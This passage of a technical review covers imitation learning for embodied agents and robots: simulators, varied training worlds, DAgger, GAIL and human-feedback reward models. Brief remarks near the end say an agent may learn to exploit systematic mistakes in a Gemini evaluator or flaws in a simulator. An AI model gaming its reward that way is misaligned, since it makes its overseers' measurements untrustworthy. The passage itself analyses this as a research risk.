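Both evaluators handled new agents but did badly on new tasks, such as arranging objects in a square when the training tasks had used arcs and triangles. The purpose-built network did no better than guessing on these. Learned evaluators like these could rank agents on familiar instructions but are a poor choice for testing whether an agent generalises to new ones. More recent vision-language models may do better, but researchers would need to check them against human ratings on the new tasks.

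### Learned simulators

Robot researchers want to replace real trials entirely by running policies in learned world models, which generate each new camera image in response to the policy's actions. The policy's mistakes then affect the images it receives next, which doesn't happen when it is scored on recordings.

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team checked such a simulator against more than 1,600 real trials in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). On familiar kinds of scene, it ranked eight versions of a policy accurately but underestimated their success rates. The team then edited the starting images to add new backgrounds, distracting toys or unfamiliar objects to pick up, and built matching scenes in the real world. For one policy, predicted and real success across these changes had a correlation of 0.86. The simulator correctly predicted that unfamiliar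 target objects would reduce success the most. In one simulated episode, a robot told to put a pink brush in a bowl reached for a banana instead.

Other simulators err in the opposite direction. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both of the simulators tested made tasks easier than they were. *PlayWorld* (2026), whose simulator learned from a robot's undirected play, reports a correlation of 0.88 between simulated and real success rates. It also describes how other simulators err by showing successes that would not happen. For example, a gripper may close on nothing, and the generated video may still show the object rising. *DreamTrue* (2026) reduced this problem with additional training, which cut the average error in estimated success rates from 12.92 to 7.08 percentage points, measured against a conventional simulator rather than real robots.

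*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports the highest agreement, a correlation of 0.983 between its simulator's estimates for six robot policies and their real success rates, with GPT-5 judging the videos. But the simulator, like *DreamTrue*'s, received the actions each policy had already taken, so the policies did not have to respond to generated images. This tests whether the simulator can predict the results of known actions, but not whether a policy would choose the same actions inside the simulator, where a slightly wrong image could cause it to act differently.

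For policies that do respond to the images, small errors can build up over a long episode. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven world models using 324,000 simulated segments, chained into episodes of about 20 to 30 segments each. The most useful world models kept following the robot's actions accurately over a whole episode, but they did not always produce the most realistic images.

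High correlations also depend on which policies the researchers tested. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that visits new states or exploits a flaw in the simulation. If a robot drops a cup in an unusual place, the resulting situation may be missing from both the robot's training data and the simulator's. Researchers can check for such errors by running some of the new policy's episodes on a real robot, especially those in which it behaves unlike the policies used to validate the simulator.

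## Training on more varied worlds

The simplest way to improve an agent's results in new worlds is to train it in more of them. This usually means adding demonstrations too, which makes it hard to tell which of the two helped. In *Simulation-Driven Imitation Learning for Biosignals-Free Shared-Autonomy Prosthetic Grasping* (2026), for instance, the success rate in unseen rooms rose from 44.2% to 57.4% as the number of training rooms went from two to eight, but each room also added 200 recordings. An experiment can separate the two effects by keeping the number of episodes fixed and changing only how many worlds they come from. The Playroom recordings have the most worlds possible for their number of episodes, with a new room for each one.

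Suppose a planning program records 1,000 walks in a single generated house, each to one of 15 objects. If it chooses targets evenly, about 67 of those walks lead to the same mug. A policy can predict them by recognising the hallway and recalling the route, but that doesn't help in any other house. With only ten episodes per house, most targets come up once or not at all. Memorising a house then reduces the loss on just those ten episodes, while learning what mugs look like and which rooms they tend to be in reduces it on thousands.

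This fits the bound that Zisselman and colleagues derived for cloned policies. Part of the bound shrinks only as the number of worlds grows, but the rest depends on the number of recordings per world, so dividing a fixed number of episodes among too many worlds could do harm.

Variety can also make the training worlds harder to master. In *Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning with Generative 3D Worlds* (2026), a robot policy trained with reinforcement learning in one generated scene succeeded 94.3% of the time in that scene and 53.2% in unseen scenes. With 50 training scenes and the same amount of computation, success fell to 80.5% in the training scenes and rose to 77.9% in unseen ones. The generalisation gap shrank from 41 percentage points to less than three.

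### A hundred houses or ten thousand

Ehsani and colleagues trained two versions of SPOC, their agent that copies shortest-path planners in ProcTHOR houses, on 100,000 episodes each. One version trained on 1,000 episodes in each of 100 houses, and the other on ten episodes in each of 10,000 houses. In new houses, the 100-house version found its target 43.5% of the time, and the 10,000-house version 57.0%.

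This is the most direct evidence that varied worlds help an imitation-trained agent in generated 3D houses. The extra houses very probably helped, but with about 200 test episodes per version, the measured difference of 13.5 points is consistent with a true benefit of anywhere from about 4 to 23 points. Another training run might also shift either score. The agent with more training houses entered 51.5% of the rooms on average, compared with 53.6% for the other version. Since it didn't search more widely, it probably became better at recognising targets or at choosing where to look.

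Success also rose with the number of training episodes, from 19.0% with 1,000 to 39.0% with 10,000 and 57.0% with 100,000. Limiting the 100,000 episodes to 100 houses therefore lowered success almost as much as cutting the number of episodes to 10,000.

Ehsani and colleagues contrast these results with earlier failures. In one experiment, agents that copied shortest paths found their targets 4.4% of the time in scanned buildings, while agents that copied people succeeded about 35% of the time. PIRLNav, which used 120 training scenes, also found that shortest paths made poor demonstrations. Ehsani and colleagues suggest that a lack of varied houses may have contributed to these failures.

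The number of training houses is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since SPOC still reached 43.5% with only 100 houses, although on a different test. SPOC also had a better image encoder and a longer memory than earlier agents. When the researchers trained it on ten frames of history instead of 100, its success at object search fell from 55.0% to 34.0%, a bigger drop than from cutting the number of houses.

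The full SPOC dataset is larger still, with about 200,000 houses of one to eight rooms and 41,133 object models of 863 types. Most of the models are household objects that the developers selected from Objaverse, a public collection of 800,000 models. By comparison, a reinforcement-learning agent with the same type of image encoder found its target 36.5% of the time after training for twice as many hours on the same hardware.

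### Testing outside the generator

Deitke and colleagues varied the number of ProcTHOR houses over a wider range, and used reinforcement learning instead of imitation to train agents to search for objects. They trained each agent until it succeeded in 80% of its training episodes, then tested it in scenes that the generator had not built. These came from ArchitecTHOR, a set of ten houses designed by artists; RoboTHOR, which has apartments divided by wall panels; HM3D, which consists of scans of real buildings; and AI2-iTHOR, which has single rooms. The table gives success rates as percentages.

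| Training houses | ArchitecTHOR | RoboTHOR | HM3D | AI2-iTHOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.3 | 8.5 | 1.6 | 28.7 |
| 100 | 18.6 | 20.9 | 10.4 | 42.0 |
| 1,000 | 17.2 | 33.1 | 4.7 | 53.0 |
| 10,000 | 27.0 | 44.5 | 9.7 | 64.9 |

In RoboTHOR and AI2-iTHOR, each tenfold increase in training houses raised success by between 11 and 14 points, with no sign of levelling off. Success in ArchitecTHOR dipped slightly at 1,000 houses, but a dip of a point or two could easily be chance. In HM3D, the agent trained in 100 houses did at least as well as the one trained in 10,000, which suggests that beyond the first hundred, more ProcTHOR houses did little to prepare an agent for scans of real buildings.

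The experiment did not hold the amount of practice fixed. An agent trained on 10,000 houses presumably needed more practice to reach 80% success, which may explain some of its advantage. SPOC's comparison is narrower but isolates the effect of variety better.

### More worlds or more recordings

In *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of level variety and dataset size separately across all 16 Procgen games. They gave each learner one million steps recorded from trained agents playing between 200 and 100,000 levels. As the number of levels grew, behavioural cloning scored much better in new levels, while its score in training levels hardly changed. The researchers then kept the number of levels at 200 and increased the data from one million steps to ten million. Scores rose slightly in both training and new levels,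 and the gap between them stayed about the same.

The first result is harder to interpret for two reasons. A million steps spread over 100,000 levels average only ten per level, so the 100,000-level dataset probably contained full episodes from only some of the levels. Mediratta and colleagues also trained a separate demonstrator for each number of levels, and one trained on 100,000 levels can rely less on memorising them than one trained on 200. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from demonstrations that were easier to generalise from.

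In most experiments with robots, varying the training worlds has mattered more than adding demonstrations. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Real2Worlds2Real*, had an AI agent build a simulated copy of a real scene and then produce variations with different objects, layouts and backgrounds. They trained a policy to stack cups, keeping the total at 1,000 demonstrations while varying the number of simulated worlds from 10 to 1,000. Success in 100 unseen scenes rose consistently with the number of worlds. When they instead added demonstrations in a fixed set of worlds, success rose at first and then levelled off. This closely matches SPOC's experiment with a robot arm, though it covers only one task.

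*HubEgo-100K* (2026) reviews an experiment with physical robots and more than 40,000 human demonstrations. When each environment had one object, the normalised score for pouring water rose from 0.14 with one training environment to 0.74 with sixteen. Performance levelled off at about 50 demonstrations for each pairing of environment and object. After that, recording in a new environment was a better use of the demonstrator's time than recording again in the same one.

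*EgoVerse* (2026) found a similar pattern in video of people doing tasks. With the total fixed at four hours, using video from more scenes improved predictions in unseen scenes. However, the study measured prediction error on human recordings, which is a weak guide to what a robot will do.

### Cloning and offline reinforcement learning

Mediratta and colleagues also compared behavioural cloning with offline reinforcement learning. Both learn from fixed recordings, but offline reinforcement learning uses the recorded rewards to estimate which actions lead to good results. It can in principle outperform a mediocre demonstrator, whereas cloning copies the demonstrator's mistakes.

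In new Procgen levels, cloning nevertheless beat all the offline methods the researchers tried, even when half the recordings came from a demonstrator that scored only half as much as the expert. Offline reinforcement learning matched or beat cloning in most games only when the researchers trained and tested on the same single level, with recordings of mixed quality. Developers had designed and tuned these methods on single environments, and the methods' advantage there did not carry over to many environments. Agents that practised in the games by ordinary reinforcement learning did better than cloning and all the offline methods.

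In *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an offline reinforcement-learning method, rather than cloning, generalised best in each of four sets of tasks for cooperating agents. The paper attributes the difference to its recordings, which ranged widely in quality, and describes the earlier study by Mediratta and colleagues as relying on expert data alone. Reliance on expert data can't fully explain the difference, because cloning also did best on that study's mixed recordings. But those recordings still averaged about three quarters of the expert's score, and cloning may lose its advantage only when the data are considerably worse. Cloning remains a sensible default when the demonstrators are competent planners or people.

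### MolmoBot

The largest recent test of simulated variety is MolmoBot, a set of robot policies from the research institute Ai2. *MolmoB0T* reports 1.7 million demonstrations, totalling 5,704 hours of robot activity, which motion planners produced with deliberate noise and retries. The demonstrations cover about 94,000 environments and more than 11,000 objects to pick up or move. Each cost one or two cents at ordinary prices for rented processors. Ai2 trained the policies by behavioural cloning, without any data from real robots.

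Ai2 then tested the policies on a real arm with unfamiliar objects, in four rooms at two institutions. The best policy succeeded in 79.2% of 120 pick-and-place trials. $\pi_{0.5}$, the successor to $\pi_0$, succeeded in 39.2%, although its training included more than 10,000 hours of real-world data. Ai2 also trained a network identical to $\pi_0$ on the simulated demonstrations. It succeeded in 46.7% of trials, compared with 9.2% for $\pi_0$. Since the two have the same design, most of the difference must come from the training data.

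The advantage over $\pi_{0.5}$ varied greatly from room to room. The table gives each policy's success rate, in per cent, over 30 trials per room.

| Room | MolmoBot | $\pi_{0.5}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Workroom | 90 | 27 |
| Kitchen | 70 | 63 |
| Bedroom | 87 | 10 |
| Office | 70 | 57 |

In the kitchen, MolmoBot had only two more successes than $\pi_{0.5}$. The camera there was placed over the robot's shoulder, as in most of the recordings used to train Ai2's version of $\pi_{0.5}$. MolmoBot had trained with cameras in random positions. Much of its overall lead may therefore come from training on varied viewpoints rather than varied houses, though the rooms also differed in their objects and furniture.

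In Ai2's *MolmoBot* (2026), the announcement of the project, the institute bets that much greater variety in environments, objects and cameras can close the gap between simulation and reality. Its own experiments support only some of this. The researchers trained policies to pick up objects and changed one property of the data at a time:

- Success rose as the number of demonstrations went from 10,000 to 50,000, all from the same 5,000 environments.
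- With 50,000 demonstrations, going from 10 to 100 classes of object helped in simulation but not on the real robot.
- With 50,000 demonstrations, adding environments had little effect in either.

This is nearly the opposite of what Mediratta and colleagues found. The real-robot tests had only 30 trials per policy, with margins of error of up to 18 points, but the simulated tests also showed no clear benefit from more environments. The difference in tasks probably explains much of the disagreement. An agent looking for a mug in a house has to cope with the floor plan, so a new house changes the whole problem, while a robot picking up a mug from a table in front of it mostly has to deal with the mug. Gu and colleagues' worlds differed in their objects as well as their backgrounds, so their results don't show that new backgrounds alone would have helped.

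*MolmoB0T* offers two further explanations. Each environment contains several rooms, so even the smallest set of environments provided many backgrounds. The policy's pretrained image encoder may already have learned to cope with new backgrounds. According to the paper, a test with fewer environments might still reveal a trend.

MolmoBot did much worse at opening doors. A policy trained only for this task opened 77.7% of doors in simulation, but a real robot opened a door in only two of nine trials. The true success rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 55%, and hardware faults disrupted five of the trials, including both successes. The robot grasped the handle in all three trials on one door but in only one of six on the other two, whose handles were on the right. Few doors in the training data had handles on that side. The simulator could produce such doors, so changing the mix of training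 worlds may help more here than adding more of them.

### What the generator leaves out

Training on more worlds helps only with the kinds of variation that developers build into them. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), training with one object in up to 16 scenes raised success in unseen scenes by more than 30 points. With unseen objects, one of the two training methods made the policy worse, and the other brought no clear gain. Training on more objects prepared the policy for new objects better than adding scenes did.

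Deitke and colleagues' results show that a generator's limits can matter a great deal when an agent is tested in scenes unlike the generated ones. Their standard agent, trained only in ProcTHOR houses, succeeded in 9% of searches in HM3D's scanned buildings. After further training on HM3D's own training scenes, it succeeded in 53%. ProcTHOR training alone was nearly enough for AI2-iTHOR, whose objects ProcTHOR largely reuses, and the same kind of extra training raised success there only from 75.7% to 77.5%.

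The physics that a simulator can model also limits the variety of training. MolmoBot's demonstrations include only rigid objects and things with hinges or slides, because its simulator can model only those accurately. Developers are extending this range, and Gu and colleagues already simulate cloth, ropes and soft objects. *MolmoB0T* states that reliable use in the real world may still require recordings from the place where the robot will work, including recordings of its own failures.

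### The imitation gap

Even if a generator could make every possible house, the demonstrations would still not show the agent how to search for an object. When the target is a mug, for example, SPOC's planner has the mug's location and goes straight to it, but the agent has to find it first. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) calls the resulting difference between the expert's policy and the learner's the imitation gap.

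They work out what cloning produces in this situation. Let $s$ be the full state, including what only the expert knows, and let $o$ be what the agent has observed. If the network can represent any policy based on $o$, the one that minimises the cloning loss is

$$\pi(a\mid o)=\mathbb{E}\left[\pi^*(a\mid s)\mid o\right],$$

the average of the expert's choices over all the training states that look the same to the agent. Suppose the planner turned left at 70% of the junctions that the agent can't tell apart. A policy that turns left with probability $p$ has an average loss of $-0.7\ln p-0.3\ln(1-p)$ there, which is lowest at $p=0.7$. The agent will turn left 70% of the time, whatever the planner would have done in this particular house.

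Training in more varied houses makes this average more accurate. The agent can learn that mugs are usually in kitchens and that a tiled floor often leads to one. But if nothing it can see from the hallway depends on the mug's position, it can't tell which way the planner would go, however many houses it has trained in.

The harm done by the averaging depends on the task. In one of Weihs and colleagues' examples, an agent stands in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end. The expert knows which end, but the agent can see only one step ahead. A sensible agent would pick a direction and keep going, but the cloned policy moves left or right with equal probability at every step until it sees an end. If each end is ten steps away, the cloned policy takes 81 steps on average to see one, instead of nine.

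That calculation assumes that the agent's position during training reveals nothing about the goal. In recordings of the expert alone, the position does reveal the goal, because an expert that has taken one step to the right is always on its way to the right-hand end. A policy that remembers its own moves would learn to choose a side at random and then stick to it, which is the sensible way to search. It would have trouble only after reaching the wrong end, because the expert never did so. SPOC receives its past actions as input, which may partly explain why it searches houses so well.

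In another example, imitation fails however good the agent's memory is. There are $N$ doors. One has a combination lock with a fixed code and a reward of 1 behind it. The rest open freely, but only one of them hides a reward of 2, and each of the others costs the agent 2. The expert knows the best door and always opens it. An agent that copies the expert picks one of the unlocked doors at random, for an expected reward of

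$$\frac{2-2(N-2)}{N-1}=-\frac{2(N-3)}{N-1}.$$

With ten doors, that is about −1.56. The agent would do better to enter the code and earn 1, but the expert never touches the lock, so no recording shows the code. More demonstrations would only bring the agent closer to choosing evenly among the unlocked doors.

Mistakes matter much less in a search for a mug, where entering the wrong room only wastes time. Ehsani and colleagues tested whether a less privileged expert would help. They recorded a planner that explored each house until the target came into view. The agent trained on these episodes succeeded in 46.5% of searches, compared with 57.0% for the one that copied shortest paths. This suggests that the imitation gap was not SPOC's main problem, but the exploring planner may just have been a poor example of how to search. In a grid version of the corridor task, Weihs and colleagues found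 that agents learned best from experts whose view was closest to their own.

Their remedy, ADVISOR, trains a second policy purely to copy the expert from the agent's observations. Where this policy can predict the expert's choices, imitation can work, so the agent learns mainly by imitation. Elsewhere, it learns mainly from rewards, which requires it to act in the world and find out what happens.

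## Training in the states the agent itself reaches

Demonstrations from more houses won't show an agent what to do after it drops a mug unless a demonstrator dropped one too. Developers can disturb the demonstrators so that the recordings include mistakes and recoveries. They can also let the agent make and learn from its own mistakes, which covers more of the situations that matter but requires a simulator, an expert willing to correct it repeatedly, or both.

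### Demonstrations with noise and retries

MolmoBot's demonstrations came from planning programs, and *MolmoB0T* explains that the software added a random error to each movement of the gripper, with a standard deviation of 10% of the distance. A 5-centimetre movement was typically off by about half a centimetre in each direction, and the software capped the error at 2 centimetres. It added no error to commands to stay still, so the noise did not shake the gripper as it closed. The planner's later movements brought the arm back towards its target, and the demonstrations included these corrections.

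The planners also went back to the start of their plans and retried when they failed to grasp an object or it slipped out. The software discarded episodes with more than three retries. An episode with a retry contains both the failure and the recovery, and cloning would learn from both. Ai2 therefore sampled moments from retries three times as often as ordinary moments, and successful grasps and completed tasks twice as often. Similar data would give a Playroom agent many examples of what to do after it grabs at a keyboard and misses.

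Ai2 did not test the noise or the retries separately, so its results don't show how much either one helped.

Zhang and colleagues provide a theory of when such noise should help. In their procedure, some recordings are ordinary demonstrations. In the rest, the demonstrator chooses an action $\pi^*(x_t)$ in state $x_t$, but the robot carries out a disturbed version of it:

$$x_{t+1}=f\big(x_t,\;\pi^*(x_t)+\sigma z_t\big).$$

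Here $f$ describes how the world responds, $z_t$ is a random disturbance of length at most 1, and $\sigma$ sets its size. The recording keeps the action the demonstrator chose, without the noise. If half the recordings are noisy, a cloned policy's total squared deviation from the demonstrator's path satisfies

$$E_{\text{acting}}\;\le\;\frac{C\,T}{\sigma^2}\,E_{\text{recorded}},$$

where $E_{\text{recorded}}$ is its error on the mixed recordings, $T$ is the number of steps and $C$ depends on the system. The bound grows in proportion to $T$, whereas the worst cases that Simchowitz and colleagues found for ordinary demonstrations grow exponentially.

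Random noise in the demonstrator's actions is enough because an agent's mistakes also affect the world through its actions. If the system magnifies small errors in some direction, it magnifies the noise in that direction too. The recordings therefore contain the largest deviations, and the demonstrator's responses to them, in the directions where the agent's own errors would grow most.

When Zhang and colleagues added large noise to the training of a simulated running robot, performance improved if the robot learned to copy the clean actions, but the results were catastrophic if it copied the noisy ones. Using only noisy recordings causes a different problem. The disturbed paths drift away from the demonstrator's normal path, so the policy learns that path less accurately.

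The theory assumes that the world and the policies respond smoothly to small changes, and that the demonstrator can recover from small disturbances. Zhang and colleagues also caution that random jolts may be undesirable in very delicate work. For an agent in a house, a bigger limitation is that noise produces only states near the demonstrator's path. Noise can move a gripper 2 centimetres off target, but no reasonable amount would make a shortest-path planner walk into the wrong bedroom and have to find its way out.

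### Committing to several actions

Many robot policies use action chunking, in which they predict a sequence of actions and carry out several before observing again. MolmoBot predicts 16 actions and carries out eight, which takes about half a second.

A policy's own corrections can make an error grow, as when a driver oversteers, so ignoring some new observations can reduce errors. Suppose a policy's reaction to a small deviation can make it five times larger, and that deviations otherwise shrink by 20% per step. If the policy reacts at every step, a deviation can grow by a factor of $5\times0.8=4$ each time. If it reacts every eight steps, the factor is $5\times0.8^8\approx0.84$, so the deviation shrinks.

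This simplifies an argument by Zhang and colleagues, who prove that, with long enough chunks, the error when acting is at most a constant multiple of the error on recordings, however long the episode is. The policy has to carry out the chunk, since predicting it but observing again after one action doesn't give the same protection.

The proof requires disturbances to fade without correction from the policy. Many robot arms meet this condition because of their low-level controllers. When Zhang and colleagues tried chunking on the simulated running robot, which is unstable, performance collapsed. The Playroom agent doesn't meet the condition either. If it turns five degrees too far, it stays five degrees off until it looks and corrects itself, so committing to a second of walking would take it further off course.

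*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, from August 2026, argues that chunking usually helps because it compensates for a policy's short memory. Its experiments used policies that saw only two frames and predicted 15 actions, and varied how many of those actions the policies carried out before observing again. With human demonstrations, an intermediate number worked best. With scripted demonstrators whose actions depended only on what the policy could see, observing after every action was best or nearly best in all four simulated tasks.

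In a furniture-assembly task, the researchers then added pauses and repeated alignment movements to the script, and committing to an intermediate number of actions again worked best. A policy that sees only two frames can't tell how long it has paused, so it may keep pausing. Committing to several actions makes it more likely to get through the pause. Policies with 16 or 20 frames of memory did best when they committed to only one or two actions. After training on 1,000 demonstrations, the best long-memory policies succeeded 93.2% of the time, compared with 90.6% for the best short-memory policy.

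These results are compatible with those of Zhang and colleagues, who found that chunking helped even when the demonstrator used only the current state. Their experiments used at most 100 demonstrations, the size at which compounding error also mattered in the newer study. Chunking probably helps little when an agent has a long memory and plenty of data, like the one in the Playroom.

### Asking the demonstrator: DAgger

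DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", collects the demonstrator's advice in situations that the agent has actually reached:

1. Train a policy on the demonstrations by behavioural cloning.
2. Let the policy act and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the demonstrator which action was right in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the data collected so far and train the policy again.
5. Repeat from step 2, then keep the policy that performs best in validation.

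Ross and colleagues, who introduced the method, also showed why it works. Recall that a policy loses at most $uT\varepsilon_\pi$, where $\varepsilon_\pi$ is its error rate in its own states and $u$ limits the cost of a single mistake. DAgger can reduce $\varepsilon_\pi$ directly, which cloning can't. Let $\varepsilon_N$ be the lowest average error that any one policy could achieve on the states visited over $N$ rounds, and let $\gamma_N$ be how much worse the successive policies did, on average, in their own states. At least one of them must do as well as the average, so its loss satisfies

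$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)\;\le\;uT(\varepsilon_N+\gamma_N).$$

For suitable training losses, $\gamma_N$ approaches zero over the rounds because each policy has trained on the states its predecessors reached. The loss then grows in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$. The proof applies only to convex losses, which neural networks don't have, so the result is only a guide for them.

The bound is also useful only if $\varepsilon_N$ is small. More rounds won't close the imitation gap, for instance, because the planner uses information that the agent can't observe. DAgger doesn't prepare an agent for new worlds unless the agent trains in enough different ones. In the Labyrinth benchmark, DAgger did better than plain cloning in the training mazes but failed in nearly every test maze.

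Unlike a planning program, people can't label millions of choices quickly. The Playroom agent makes about 430 choices in an average task, so labelling every choice in 10,000 episodes would require 4.3 million answers. At one second each, that is about 1,200 hours of work per round. The person would also have to name the right movement without controlling the body, which is harder than playing. Since almost every episode takes place in a room that will never occur again, an answer is useful only if the network can generalise from it to other rooms.

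Human-gated DAgger reduces the work by collecting corrections only when the agent is failing. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, the researchers watched failed episodes, marked the moment when someone should have stepped in, reset the simulator to that moment and recorded a correction. Each of three rounds added 40 corrections. A script supplied the corrections, but marking the moments still took so much work that the researchers tested only five of the 15 chunk lengths.

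The corrections mainly fixed basic failures, such as missed insertions. Policies with a short memory still endlessly repeated the same alignment movement, because the corrections contained similar repetitions. Even when an expert gives corrections in the states the agent reaches, the policy may be unable to follow them.

DeepMind tried a live version of this in the Playhouse. One person gave the agent instructions while a second watched, took control when the agent was failing, and then handed control back. The recordings contain both the agent's mistakes and the human corrections. DeepMind used them for the human judgements described below.

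### Rewarding human-looking situations: GAIL

Generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL, needs no new advice from the demonstrators. It trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell human recordings from the agent's episodes. The discriminator's output $D(s)$ is the estimated probability that situation $s$ comes from a human recording. The agent receives the reward

$$r(s)=-\ln\big(1-D(s)\big),$$

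and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to repeat actions that lead to high rewards. If the discriminator is as accurate as possible, this reward is equal to

$$r(s)=\ln\left(1+\frac{d_{\pi^*}(s)}{d_\pi(s)}\right),$$

where $d_{\pi^*}$ and $d_\pi$ are the state distributions of the demonstrators and the agent. A situation that people reach nine times as often as the agent earns 2.3, while one that the agent reaches nine times as often as people earns 0.1. As the agent moves towards the more human situations, the rewards even out. In the ideal case, training ends when the two distributions are the same.

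This reward teaches the agent to recover from mistakes. Suppose it has missed the blue keyboard and is facing a bare wall. In the recordings, people told to lift an object were usually holding it soon afterwards, so standing still doesn't resemble the recordings and brings little reward. If the agent happens to turn back and pick up the keyboard, its reward rises and it becomes more likely to turn back next time, without anyone having to label the correct action.

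The discriminator in standard GAIL takes both states and actions as input. DeepMind's took only short sequences of images and the accompanying text, and the agent learned which actions people chose through behavioural cloning. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* describes an episode in which the agent received reward as it found a white robot and put it on the bed. When the researchers reran the discriminator on the same video with a different colour in the instruction, the reward was low, so the discriminator had learned something about whether the behaviour matched the request.

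In the Playroom experiment where agents had to put a particular object on a bed, an agent trained with GAIL but no cloning never improved on its random starting point, even with auxiliary losses to improve its perception. An untrained agent almost never does anything that looks human, so it has few successes to build on. Adding GAIL to cloning gave reasonable results, but adding the auxiliary losses instead helped at least as much, and combining all three worked best.

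In the full language games, DeepMind let two copies of the agent practise together. One played the setter and made up an instruction, while the other played the solver and earned rewards from the discriminator. Early in training, the setter often asked for impossible things, which wasted the solver's practice, so in half of the solver's practice episodes DeepMind recreated a recorded room and replayed the human setter's behaviour. The table gives success rates in per cent, based on human raters' judgements, for the solver alone and for episodes in which the same agent played both roles.

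| Training | Solver | Both roles |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 20.12 | 10.38 |
| Cloning and auxiliary losses | 37.28 | 23.59 |
| The same, with practice and GAIL | 46.80 | 33.89 |
| The same, with replayed human setters | 57.02 | 39.58 |

Practice and generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) added 9.5 points to the solver's score, and practising with replays of human setters added another 10.2. The test also used replayed setters, which might have favoured an agent that had practised with them, but that agent did just as well with live people.

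The reason for the gain is less clear. Practice trained the agent in states it reached by itself, but it probably also exposed the agent to many rooms that were not in the recordings, and the comparison can't separate the two effects. Restricting practice to the rooms in the recordings would show how much of the gain came from training in the agent's own states.

Demonstrations were at least as valuable to agents that also practised. DeepMind trained agents on amounts of data ranging from a sixteenth of the recordings to all of them, and each doubling of the data raised scores on the scripted tasks by about the same amount. On instruction-following tasks, the agent with GAIL gained more from each doubling than the agent without it.

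DeepMind noticed that agents tended to behave badly when the discriminator began to misclassify human episodes it had not trained on, which is a sign of overfitting. The discriminator also rewards agents for resembling human players, whether or not they succeed, so an agent that matched the players perfectly would make the same mistakes as often as they did.

### Learning from human judgements

People can judge directly whether an agent succeeds, but this is inefficient when the agent rarely does. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a rater will watch about 1,000 episodes before seeing a success. A yes-or-no judgement of this agent gives at most 0.011 bits of information on average, compared with 0.99 bits for an agent that succeeds 57% of the time. DeepMind therefore trained its agents by imitation first and then used human judgements to improve them.

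*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how this worked in the Playhouse. People gave instructions to a cloned agent, and raters watched the recordings and marked moments of progress, such as picking up the right object, or regress, such as dropping it on the floor. DeepMind collected about 5.1 million marks on 364,690 episodes, including some played entirely by people.

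It used the marks to train a reward model, a network that assigns a score $U$ to everything that has happened in an episode so far. Raters compared moments within one episode because two different episodes, with different rooms and tasks, are hard to compare. The model estimates the probability that a later moment $t'$ is better than an earlier moment $t$ as

$$P(t'\text{ better than }t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(U_{t'}-U_t)}}.$$

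A positive mark between moments $t$ and $t'$ trains the model to raise $U_{t'}$ relative to $U_t$, and a negative mark does the reverse. DeepMind also gave the model false examples, such as good behaviour paired with the wrong instruction, so that it would learn to take the instruction into account.

The agent's reward at each step was the change in score, $U_{t+1}-U_t$. These changes add up to the difference between the final score and the initial one. If dropping an object lowers the score as much as picking it up raised it, the agent gains nothing by repeatedly picking it up and dropping it. DeepMind trained the agent on these rewards in recreated rooms with replayed human setters, while continuing the cloning.

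On the scripted task of putting one object next to another, cloning alone stopped improving after about 700,000 updates. Adding reinforcement learning roughly doubled the success rate. The agent trained with both methods also beat a cloned agent with more than twice as many parameters. In live sessions it succeeded 89% of the time, about 93% of the rate for human players, and it finished tasks faster than the cloned agent. The gains were larger for movement than for answering questions.

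The agents that DeepMind rewarded only for the six scripted tasks also practised in states they reached themselves, yet they coped badly with people's own requests. If the reward doesn't cover what users will ask for, this practice makes the agent skilled at something narrower. The human marks probably worked better because they came from thousands of improvised requests.

A reward model is reliable only for behaviour similar to what raters have judged. As the agent changes, it reaches situations that are missing from the reward model's training data, so the developers need new ratings. DeepMind tested repeated rounds of data collection and training on one kind of task, building towers. It collected 55,000 episodes with the cloned agent, trained an improved agent, and then collected 66,000 more with that one. After the second round, the agent scored higher than people on this task, but training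 this one skill had taken more than 120,000 human sessions.

The method may also make an agent short-sighted. Raters tend to mark immediate progress, so an agent may learn to avoid a step that looks like a setback even when it is the only way to reach the goal. For example, an agent carrying a toy might not put it down to open a door.

### SIMA 2's practice with Gemini

DeepMind later used a language model, instead of people, to set tasks and rate the agent's attempts. According to *SIMA 2*, Gemini can invent tasks for the agent in a new environment and reward its attempts, and the agent can learn new skills there without human demonstrations of them. The Decoder's *Deepmind's latest AI agent learns by exploring unfamiliar games and AI-built worlds* reports that Gemini first supplies examples and feedback, and that the agent then generates its own training data, evaluates it and learns from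 the results. DeepMind also tried this in worlds generated by Genie 3.

Letting an agent practise in each new world removes much of the human labour that makes DAgger and human feedback expensive when the worlds keep changing. But the agent is then no longer being tested on an unseen world, so later success there shows that it can adapt, not that its original policy generalised. For many users that would be just as useful, provided failures during learning are acceptable.

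The reward is the weak point, because in worlds generated by Genie 3, Gemini has to judge success from the images alone. The evaluators that DeepMind tested in 2023 were poor at judging new kinds of task, which are what an agent meets in an unfamiliar world. Newer models are much better at interpreting video, but an agent can still learn to exploit any systematic mistake the evaluator makes. The Decoder also reports that SIMA 2 still struggles with tasks that have many steps and has limited memory.

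### Stopping instead of acting

An agent that hasn't learned what to do in a situation could stop and let someone else take over. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) study how an agent might decide when to stop if the test world responds differently from the training world. Their learner has ordinary demonstrations from the training world, but from the test world it has only the states that the same expert visited, not the expert's actions. It should seldom stop in the training world, and in the test world it should do nearly as well as the expert until it stops.

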